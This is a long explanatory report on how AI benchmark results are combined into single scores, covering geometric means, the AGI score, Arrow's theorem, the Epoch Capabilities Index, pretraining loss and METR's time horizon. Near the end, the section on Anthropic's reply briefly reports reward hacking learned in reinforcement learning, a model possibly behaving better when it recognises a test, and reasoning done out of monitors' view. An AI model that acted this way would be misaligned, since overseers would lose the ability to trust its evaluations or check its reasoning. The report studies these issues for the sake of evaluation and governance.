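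The results aren't equally reliable, but a simple average gives them equal weight. A plasma result may depend on two or three discharges, whereas each BEHAVIOR result comes from 2,000 episodes.

### How the baseline can reverse a ranking

The usual remedy for mismatched units is to divide each score by a reference score. Suppose system X scores 10 and 100 on two tasks where higher is better, and system Y scores 20 and 40.

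| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, raw score | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Y, raw score | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Y divided by X | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| X divided by Y | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The baseline system scores 1 by definition. With X as the baseline, Y scores 1.2, so it looks 20% better. With Y as the baseline, X scores 1.5, so it looks 50% better, even though neither system has changed.

The reversal happens because the choice of baseline also sets each task's weight. Dividing by X's scores makes a point on task 1 count ten times as much as a point on task 2, while dividing by Y's makes it count only twice as much. Human-normalised Atari scores have the same problem, since a game counts for more when the reference player was bad at it.

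### The geometric mean

In computer engineering, where people have long compared machines by their times on a set of programs, Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the *geometric mean* for normalised results. To calculate it, multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root. For the two systems above:

- X: √(10 × 100) = 31.6
- Y: √(20 × 40) = 28.3

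By geometric mean, X is ahead by a factor of 1.12 whichever system is the baseline. Dividing by a reference score changes every system's geometric mean in the same proportion, so the choice of baseline can't reverse the ranking.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, accepted that the geometric mean was consistent but called it "consistently wrong". In one of Smith's examples, a computer takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 on another, while a second computer takes 10 and 100. Their geometric means are identical, although the first computer needs 1,001 seconds to finish both and the second needs only 110. Smith advised adding up the times before normalising.

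Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, replies that adding up the times assumes a computer runs the programs one after another. A benchmark suite often represents many kinds of program, with no natural reason to give any of them more weight. The geometric mean then makes sense because it gives equal credit for equal percentage gains. Smith and Nematallah therefore disagree more about what the buyer wants from the computer than about arithmetic.

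Smith's method doesn't work for the four domains because lap times and shape errors can't be meaningfully added together. The geometric mean can be used, but it would give a 10% gain in drone speed the same credit as a 10% gain in a robot's success rate. Treating those gains as equally valuable is a judgement that needs to be justified.

Another problem with the geometric mean is that a zero on any one task makes the whole score zero, however well the system does on the others. The Delft network can't fold a shirt and a shirt-folding robot can't control a plasma, so the geometric mean over the four domains would be zero for nearly every existing system.

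The geometric mean also depends on which variable goes into the formula. A robot whose success rate rises from 90% to 95% has about 6% more successes but half as many failures. Its odds of success, another measure that Lewis discusses, rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a 2.1-fold gain. All three descriptions are correct, and the geometric mean provides no basis for choosing among them.

The choice can matter a great deal. The geometric mean of the three growth figures for games, manipulation and racing is about 9-fold. We could instead measure how far the games and manipulation scores fell short of 100%. That shortfall shrank 5.3-fold in games and 1.7-fold in manipulation. Combining these figures with the same 1.28-fold increase in drone speed gives a geometric mean of about 2.3-fold.

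### Shared scales, trade-offs and prediction

A better averaging method can't settle whether the scores belong in one total. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes three problems here that people often treat as one.

Component scores are *commensurable* if a difference of a given size means the same thing on each of them. Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make a gain of 0.05 in law mean the same as a gain of 0.05 in arithmetic. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. If systems range from 0 to 90 on games but only from 85 to 90 on manipulation, games will largely decide the ranking.

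*Compensability* is whether a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Any weighted sum allows this trade-off. That may be harmless in a general description of a system, but a tokamak operator wouldn't accept more disruptions in return for a neater plasma shape. Reynolds, drawing on decision theory, describes weights as preferences that depend on the range of the scores, rather than as facts about how important each domain is.

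*Projectibility* is whether the total supports claims about more than the tests that went into it. A total can predict something useful even if it doesn't measure any single ability, and a carefully built total can fail to predict anything.

Reynolds illustrates the last two problems with an invented law firm that uses AI to draft two kinds of memo. The firm will accept a defect rate of at most 3% after lawyers have checked the work. The rate is 0.5% for one kind of memo (1 in 200) and 9% for the other (18 in 200). With separate figures, the firm can approve the first use and reject the second, but the pooled rate of 4.75% would lead it to reject both.

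Some evidence suggests that overall scores are a poor guide to results on individual questions or other tests. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. The average score typically changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven, because gains and losses cancelled out in the average. In another study, researchers ranked language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour on corresponding tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism, models that ranked higher on one tended to rank lower on the other.

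The relationship between tests can also change as AI models change. In a preliminary analysis that Reynolds cites, Krakauer found that one underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are very few, but the drop is a reason not to assume that a total will summarise newer models as well as it did older ones.

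### The AGI score

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper's AGI score, from 0 to 100%, is a simple average over ten cognitive domains.

The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how people's results on many tests vary together. Each domain has a list of tasks, such as remembering a story or finding the odd one out in a set of pictures. People judge whether an AI system can do each task, so two graders may reach different totals.

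The table gives published results for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) as percentages of the marks available in each domain. Both models are now well behind the leading ones. The last column gives alternative weights that *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) offers as an illustration.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 12% |
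| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 13% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 14% |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 8% |
| Speed | 30 | 30 | 6% |
| **AGI score, equal weights** | **27** | **57** | |

The score has the advantage that the theory fixes all ten domains before anyone tests a system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits it for this, because a system can't pass by excelling on a favourable selection of domains.

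Hendrycks and colleagues' score is of limited use for comparing the four domains because they deliberately excluded physical abilities such as motor skill and touch. They wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors, so a robot hand as good as a surgeon's would not raise the score. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen.

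Mind and body are also harder to separate in robotics than the exclusion implies. A robot that drops a cup may have a poor gripper, or it may have misjudged where the cup was.

Critics most often object to equal weighting. Reynolds points out that a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage still earns 9 points from those two domains, although being unable to retain anything new is a more basic failing than being slow. Equal weighting makes the strong assumption that all ten abilities matter equally, even if it looks neutral.

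Reynolds's proposed weights don't fix this problem. Applied to the published results, they raise GPT-4's score from 27 to about 30 and GPT-5's from 57 to about 64, because they give less weight to memory storage, where both models scored zero. Reynolds relies on separate tests, repeated after a delay, to detect abilities that don't last.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of the criticism. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading". Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and they compare it to a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole capability profile alongside the total.

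### Penalising imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains but changes the average. The method uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down still more. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the three results are 50, 30 and 18. As *p* decreases, a high score in one domain makes up for less of a low score in another, and as *p* approaches −∞ only the weakest domain counts.

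Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. The 58 is GPT-5's total in the first version of the AGI score. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's on the ordinary average and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's, so the stricter measure gives lower scores but shows faster relative progress.

Both models scored zero on memory storage, so their true geometric means are zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a floor of one-millionth of full marks, and reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. A floor of 1% would give about 39. Because the result can be 0, 16 or 39 depending on the floor, we can't learn much about GPT-5 from it. The floor also affects the combined figure of 24.

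As supporting evidence, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24 is closer than 58 to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the makers of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-4's 7 is similarly close to its 6% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This evidence is weak because a percentage on a puzzle test and a percentage of human ability are on different scales, so there is no reason they should match. The comparison also covers only two models.

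Penalising imbalance is easier to justify when the question is whether one system is general. People's mental abilities depend on each other, and a system with no lasting memory will struggle with many long tasks. But the penalty makes the score a poor guide to the best that AI can do in any one domain, since a drone that beats every human pilot is just as dangerous if it can't read.

### Combining rankings

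Combining only the rankings might avoid the problem of units, but a majority vote across domains can fail to produce a winner. Suppose three companies compete in racing, manipulation and games. They rank A, B, C in racing, B, C, A in manipulation, and C, A, B in games. A beats B in two of the three domains, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so every company loses to another by majority vote.

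The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty is general. With at least two voters and three options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- It puts A above B whenever every voter does.
- Its order for A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two, whatever other options exist.
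- No single voter always decides the outcome.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies the theorem to AI by treating models as the options and metrics as the voters. Average rank, a common choice, breaks the condition about other options. Suppose company P beats Q in racing and manipulation, while Q beats P in games. P has the better average rank. Two new companies then enter and finish behind both in racing and manipulation but between Q and P in games. P's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, and Q's are 2, 2 and 1, so Q has the better average even though neither company's performance has changed.

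Arrow's theorem rules out only a method that works for all possible sets of rankings, so it doesn't show that every combined ranking is arbitrary. The rankings that occur in practice may be easier to combine. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen identified conditions under which majority voting gives a consistent result. With an odd number of benchmarks, for example, it is enough that in any group of three models, at least one never ranks last of the three on any benchmark. The three companies above don't meet this condition because each comes last in at least one ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some critics also think it unreasonable to demand all of Arrow's conditions.

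Sen also questioned whether rankings are all we have. A voter's ballot may give only an order, but someone judging which policy is best for a population might also know how much each person gains or loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Sen's view that using such information can be justifiable and even necessary. Arrow thought comparing people's welfare in this way was meaningless.

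AI evaluation is closer to Sen's case than to an election, because benchmarks produce scores as well as rankings. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a composite index. But Sen's way around the theorem works only if the sizes of gains can be compared between voters, or here between domains, which is the commensurability problem again. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) argues that even with full comparability, the workable rules must ignore a range of questions about how welfare is distributed.

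Arrow's theorem assumes that every voter ranks every option. The four domains fail to meet this more basic condition, because a domain can't rank systems that can't perform its task. Drone racing, for example, can't provide a ranking that includes a plasma controller.

### Price indices and the search for weights

Unlike things can be combined into one number. Governments measure inflation with a consumer price index, which combines price changes for rent, bread and haircuts, weighting each by how much households spend on the item. The index is useful enough to guide wages and pensions.

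Suppose a household spends $750 a month on rent and $250 on food. If rent rises by 4% and food by 8%, the weighted average is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 8% = 5%. Adding up the bills gives the same answer, since the household now pays $780 and $270, or $1,050. Weighting by spending is therefore equivalent to the method Smith recommended for computers, adding up first and normalising afterwards. The index has a clear meaning because it measures the cost of buying the same things as before.

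The reply to critics of a single AI score is therefore a good one, because results in different units can be combined if there is a defensible source of weights. People dispute details of price indices, such as whether to use last year's shopping basket or this year's, but most accept the measure itself.

It is hard to find an equivalent of spending to use as a weight. Nematallah's rule is that weights should come from the relation between what we measure and what we care about, which requires deciding first what we care about. Prize money is one possible weight, since more than one domain offers it in dollars. The 2019 AlphaPilot drone race offered $1 million and the ARC-AGI-3 grand prize was $700,000, but weighting racing at 1 and games at 0.7 would mostly reflect how much sponsors chose to offer.

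Economic value is a more serious candidate. Suppose a company spends $9 million a year on handling goods and $1 million on inspecting roofs. If robots could do 40% of the handling and drones 80% of the inspection, AI could do 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44% of the work by cost. An investor or a labour ministry could use this figure. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also recommends measuring usage, economic impact or what people will pay, but warns that these measures take longer to appear and are harder to collect.

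Economic weights are hard to assign to plasma control. Nobody steers a plasma by hand, so there are no wages or working hours to base a weight on, and no commercial fusion plant sells electricity. The weight today would be close to zero, but it could become very large if fusion power succeeded, even if the controllers did not change.

Weights based on spending also change as AI improves. If robots made handling almost free, the company might spend only $500,000 a year on it, and handling would fall from 90% of the index to a third just as AI became very good at it. Keeping the old weights would avoid this, but over time they would no longer match actual spending.

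Money measures a product's value, which may have little to do with how capable it is. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which earns billions without being generally intelligent. For the same reason, they reject defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, a definition OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered.

Spending is an especially bad guide to abilities that people fear. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI" as AI that can engineer and produce pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and distinguish it from AGI because it could arrive earlier. Almost nobody would openly pay for that ability, so an index with economic weights would reflect it only indirectly, perhaps through sales of the same system for drug research.

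## Composite indices: the Epoch Capabilities Index and pretraining loss

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines AI models' scores on 41 benchmarks. A price index takes its weights from household spending, but the ECI's weights come from the test results themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that took several of them, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on harder ones. Epoch therefore doesn't have to decide how much a point in mathematics is worth in programming. It does choose which benchmarks to include, though, and a collection with many mathematics tests will favour models that are good at mathematics.

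### How scores become an index

The method is a form of item response theory. Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI relates them with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. As capability rises, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again towards 100%. The slope sets how steep the middle of the curve is.

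Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, the original puzzle test from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. The formula gives it a predicted score of 72% on ARC-AGI (0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966) and 59% on WeirdML (0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368).

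| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty better than WeirdML does, but it barely separates models far above it. By the same formula, models at 170 and 180 would both score more than 99% on ARC-AGI, while on WeirdML they would score about 88% and 94%.

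In this example, one more point on the index raises the odds of success (the expected score divided by the gap between that score and 100%) by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI, so a point has a definite but different meaning on each benchmark.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. No expected score would change if Epoch added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if it doubled them all and halved the slopes. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes both by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, percentage differences between scores are meaningless, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

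A computer program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best account for all the scores. Epoch's method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, and the published index is the average of the range for capability. The method also allows for chance variation in scores. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points for a model that should get 50%, it assumes they vary by 6 points for one that should get 90%.

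On the index, Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is at 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data don't show which model is better. Both are clearly ahead of GPT-4, which scores 126.2.

### Linking one test to another

The method can estimate how a model would score on a test it never took. Suppose, as an invented example, that every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 73% on test 1 and 50% on test 2. A score of 73% puts P 10 points above the difficulty of test 1, and a score of 50% puts it level with test 2, so test 2 must be 10 points harder than test 1. Model Q then takes test 2 and scores 73%. Q is therefore 10 points above P and 20 points above test 1, so it should score 88% on test 1.

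P links the two tests, and without it we could infer nothing about how Q would do on test 1. In practice the slopes are also unknown and the scores are noisy, so the method needs many such links. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after adjustment to a common range, lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores near the ends of the range give little information, since a model that gets 0% may have narrowly failed or been far from succeeding.

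Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them.

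### How much one number captures

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities. They chose one for simplicity, then checked how much information it lost.

The measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for. The average R² was 0.71 across benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 across those with more than 40. Both averages use the scores that went into the fit, so they measure how well one number summarises known results, which is easier than predicting new ones.

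A stricter check used METR's time horizons, which played no part in fitting the index. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models METR had measured to fit a line relating index score to the logarithm of the time horizon. On the remaining 40%, the line had an R² of 0.85. Replacing the index with GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath gave a higher R² than the index, 0.97, but with data from only about ten models.

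The index can also track a trend after individual benchmarks stop being informative. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by about 0.55 a year on the paper's original scale. That is roughly 13 points a year on Epoch's current scale, which implies a gain of about 11 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. The actual gain was 12.5 points, close to the forecast, although the interval for Fable 5 is consistent with any gain from 9 to 16 points.

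Changes in the trend matter more to anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development. The best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40%, in October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of models that reason at length before answering and the growing use of reinforcement learning to train them.

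Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested this by fitting several curves to the historical data, including a straight line and one that steepens, and comparing how well each predicted points left out of the fit. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three cover much the same language models, and people who build benchmarks tend to test what developers are working on. One change in the industry's priorities could therefore steepen all three curves.

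### Signs of more than one dimension

Because the formula gives each model a single capability number and its S-shaped curve always rises, it predicts that a model with a higher index will beat one with a lower index on every benchmark.

Real models often depart from this rule. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repairs, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google on images.

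Epoch has described a second factor in benchmark scores, which it calls "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models, and it publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Krakauer found a drop in the share of variation explained by one factor, which also suggests that newer models differ from one another in more ways than older ones did.

A single scale fits people even less well. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many language models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single scale would have to place people above those models on both tests or below them on both.

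Researchers outside Epoch have therefore rebuilt the index with four abilities for each test-taker. A benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the formula becomes:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The θs are the abilities, the *a*s are the benchmark's weights, *d* is its difficulty and *g* is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a four-option exam. The researchers added human test-takers at nine levels, from average people to committees of experts. They named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks, and older question-and-answer tests.

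By the summer of 2026, the best models outperformed every human group on scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but not experts. On long tasks, they were about level with skilled generalists. Humans still led on the older tests, but this means little because nobody had run those tests on the newest models.

The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a version with one ability, but it was much less stable. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and repeated runs produced different sets of four abilities. The runs produced consistent abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that a new release usually improves on the one before. Even then, four out of ten runs placed the human groups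 differently.

The four-ability formula also adds the abilities up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another, as in any weighted sum. The calculation for a stricter version, in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, did not converge.

Narrowly specialized language models are also a problem for the single index. If developers train a model mainly for mathematics and it has four suitable scores, all on mathematics tests, it qualifies for a general capability number, which will overstate how well it writes software.

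### Why a racing drone has no index

Weak links between datasets make scores hard to compare even among language models. Anthropic runs its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal data overlaps only sparsely with the public data, so the two indices are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 on Epoch's index. Its score on Anthropic's is 169.9, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of charts that Anthropic published in December. The 7.4-point gap equals more than half a year of progress at the trend rate.

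A drone-racing network shares no benchmarks with the models in the index. The most reliable Delft network finished 88% of its flights. With an assumed slope of 0.1, the formula puts its capability about 20 points above the difficulty of the course. Its index could be 150 and the course's difficulty 130, or they could be 250 and 230, and the fit would be equally good. Both anchors are language models that have never flown the course, so more flights would not show which pair is right. A plasma controller has the same problem, and its results are usually centimetres of shape error, which somebody would first have to convert into a score between 0 and 1.

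The four-score rule excludes these systems, but relaxing it would only add meaningless numbers to the leaderboard. If several networks raced on the same course, or a network and a PID controller controlled the same tokamak, item response theory could rank them against each other. But each course or tokamak would have its own scale, and there would be no way to align the scales.

General-purpose systems partly solve this problem. Language models play the ARC-AGI-3 games and also take written tests, so those games can be placed on the scale, although the specialist programs that play Atari can't. GPT-6 Astra could link robot manipulation to the scale. On the 14 BEHAVIOR tasks where Larchenko and colleagues compared it with their learned policy, Astra averaged 0.639 and the policy 0.108.

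One link is still not enough, because it can't determine the slope. When we treat those averages as benchmark scores, the policy is 13 points below Astra if the slope is 0.2 and 54 points below if it is 0.05. To estimate the slope, several general-purpose models of different strengths would have to take the same robot tests. Astra's result also depended heavily on the tools the team built for it, so the link would partly measure those tools.

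Pilots could link drone racing to written exams by taking both, but the link is useful only if the tests depend on the same ability. The TII drone, using motion capture, had a faster average lap than the champion Minchan Kim. If Kim also sat a biology exam, a single-number index based on those two tests would imply that the drone would do better than Kim at biology. Language models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, but nobody has shown a similar relationship between flying and biology.

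### Pretraining loss as a common yardstick

Pretraining loss needs no links, because every language model can take the same test, predicting the next token of a fixed text. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Researchers look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.51, and their average is 0.94. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

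Loss is easier to interpret when converted to a typical probability by reversing the logarithm. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on the company's own code, and that an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 47% and 48% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, which corresponds to about 50%. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.7 in roughly two and a half months, and to 0.68 in roughly four.

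Pachocki argues that better prediction is the main source of new abilities and that most other methods are only "harnessing" the intelligence it produces, so even a gain of two percentage points could matter. On this view, pretraining loss reflects a wide range of abilities, including those that nobody has thought to test. It doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, the stage in which some risky behaviour may arise.

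However, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, two models might answer four questions, each with two possible answers. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all four right, with an average loss of 0.67. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on three questions and 0.3 on the fourth, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is 0.31.

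The OpenAI figures also have weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the text sample is small.

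The acceleration also appears at different times in the loss and the index. The ECI sped up in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. The loss began to fall quickly only in February 2026, according to lines fitted by Cotra, Denain and their co-author, and the index has not accelerated to the same degree since. A regulator who had watched only the loss would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025, which came from later stages of training.

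### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Part of the evidence comes from models whose loss and capability index conflict. The figures below, as reported by 机器之心, use Anthropic's version of the index. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared.

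| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit set at a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three Claude models have the same loss, but their index scores differ by more than 10 points. The mismatch between loss and index score is smaller for Anthropic's newest models. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

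These cases show that loss does not measure the ability of a finished system. They are weaker evidence against using loss to measure what pretraining contributes, since o3 gained its advantage over GPT-4o through reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 with the same training. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so a rule that combined loss with tests of finished models would fit the proposal.

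Kaplan's objection about gaming is harder to answer. A developer could make its loss look worse by changing the final phase of pretraining or by training partly on a different objective, without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. To lower its capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests.

A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards small base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for that stage, and a flaw in the rewards of even one can teach a model to cheat for higher scores. Kaplan offers some evidence that larger base models behave better. Four recent Claude models went through the same later training, and their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits (lower is better) fell as the base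 models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when it recognised a test.

OpenAI, however, has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated monitors to check. Kaplan accepts this, but argues that AI monitors will also improve with better pretraining, and concludes that restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk.

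### How little compute a leading model needs

Anthropic's reply also casts doubt on training compute, the proxy for capability that lawmakers have used most. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took much less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ to define a frontier model, so some of the year's strongest models don't meet their definitions. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. A company that set no limit on its own research might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in one training run, although it would still need enormous computing power for experiments and synthetic data.

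In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. backslashN concludes that if leading models need so little compute, someone could train a dangerous one on unmonitored machines, despite international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

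Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have also agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them, with access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

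This is closer to a capability profile than a single number, but all its measures describe language models and the companies that train them, so a new champion racing drone would not change any of them.

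## Task suites: METR's time horizon

A drone-racing network can't have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) because it shares no tests with the language models there. METR's *time horizon* doesn't require shared tests. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and rates an AI system by the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. In principle, any task that people can do has a length in minutes, so human time could be a common unit for domains whose own measures, such as lap times and shape errors, can't be compared directly.

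### From task times to a horizon

METR hires people to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes and a fourth fails, the length is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes.

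The AI then attempts every task six times, and an automatic check scores each attempt. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A stronger system has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a system has an α of 3.6 and a β of 0.6, with time in minutes.

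| Human time | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

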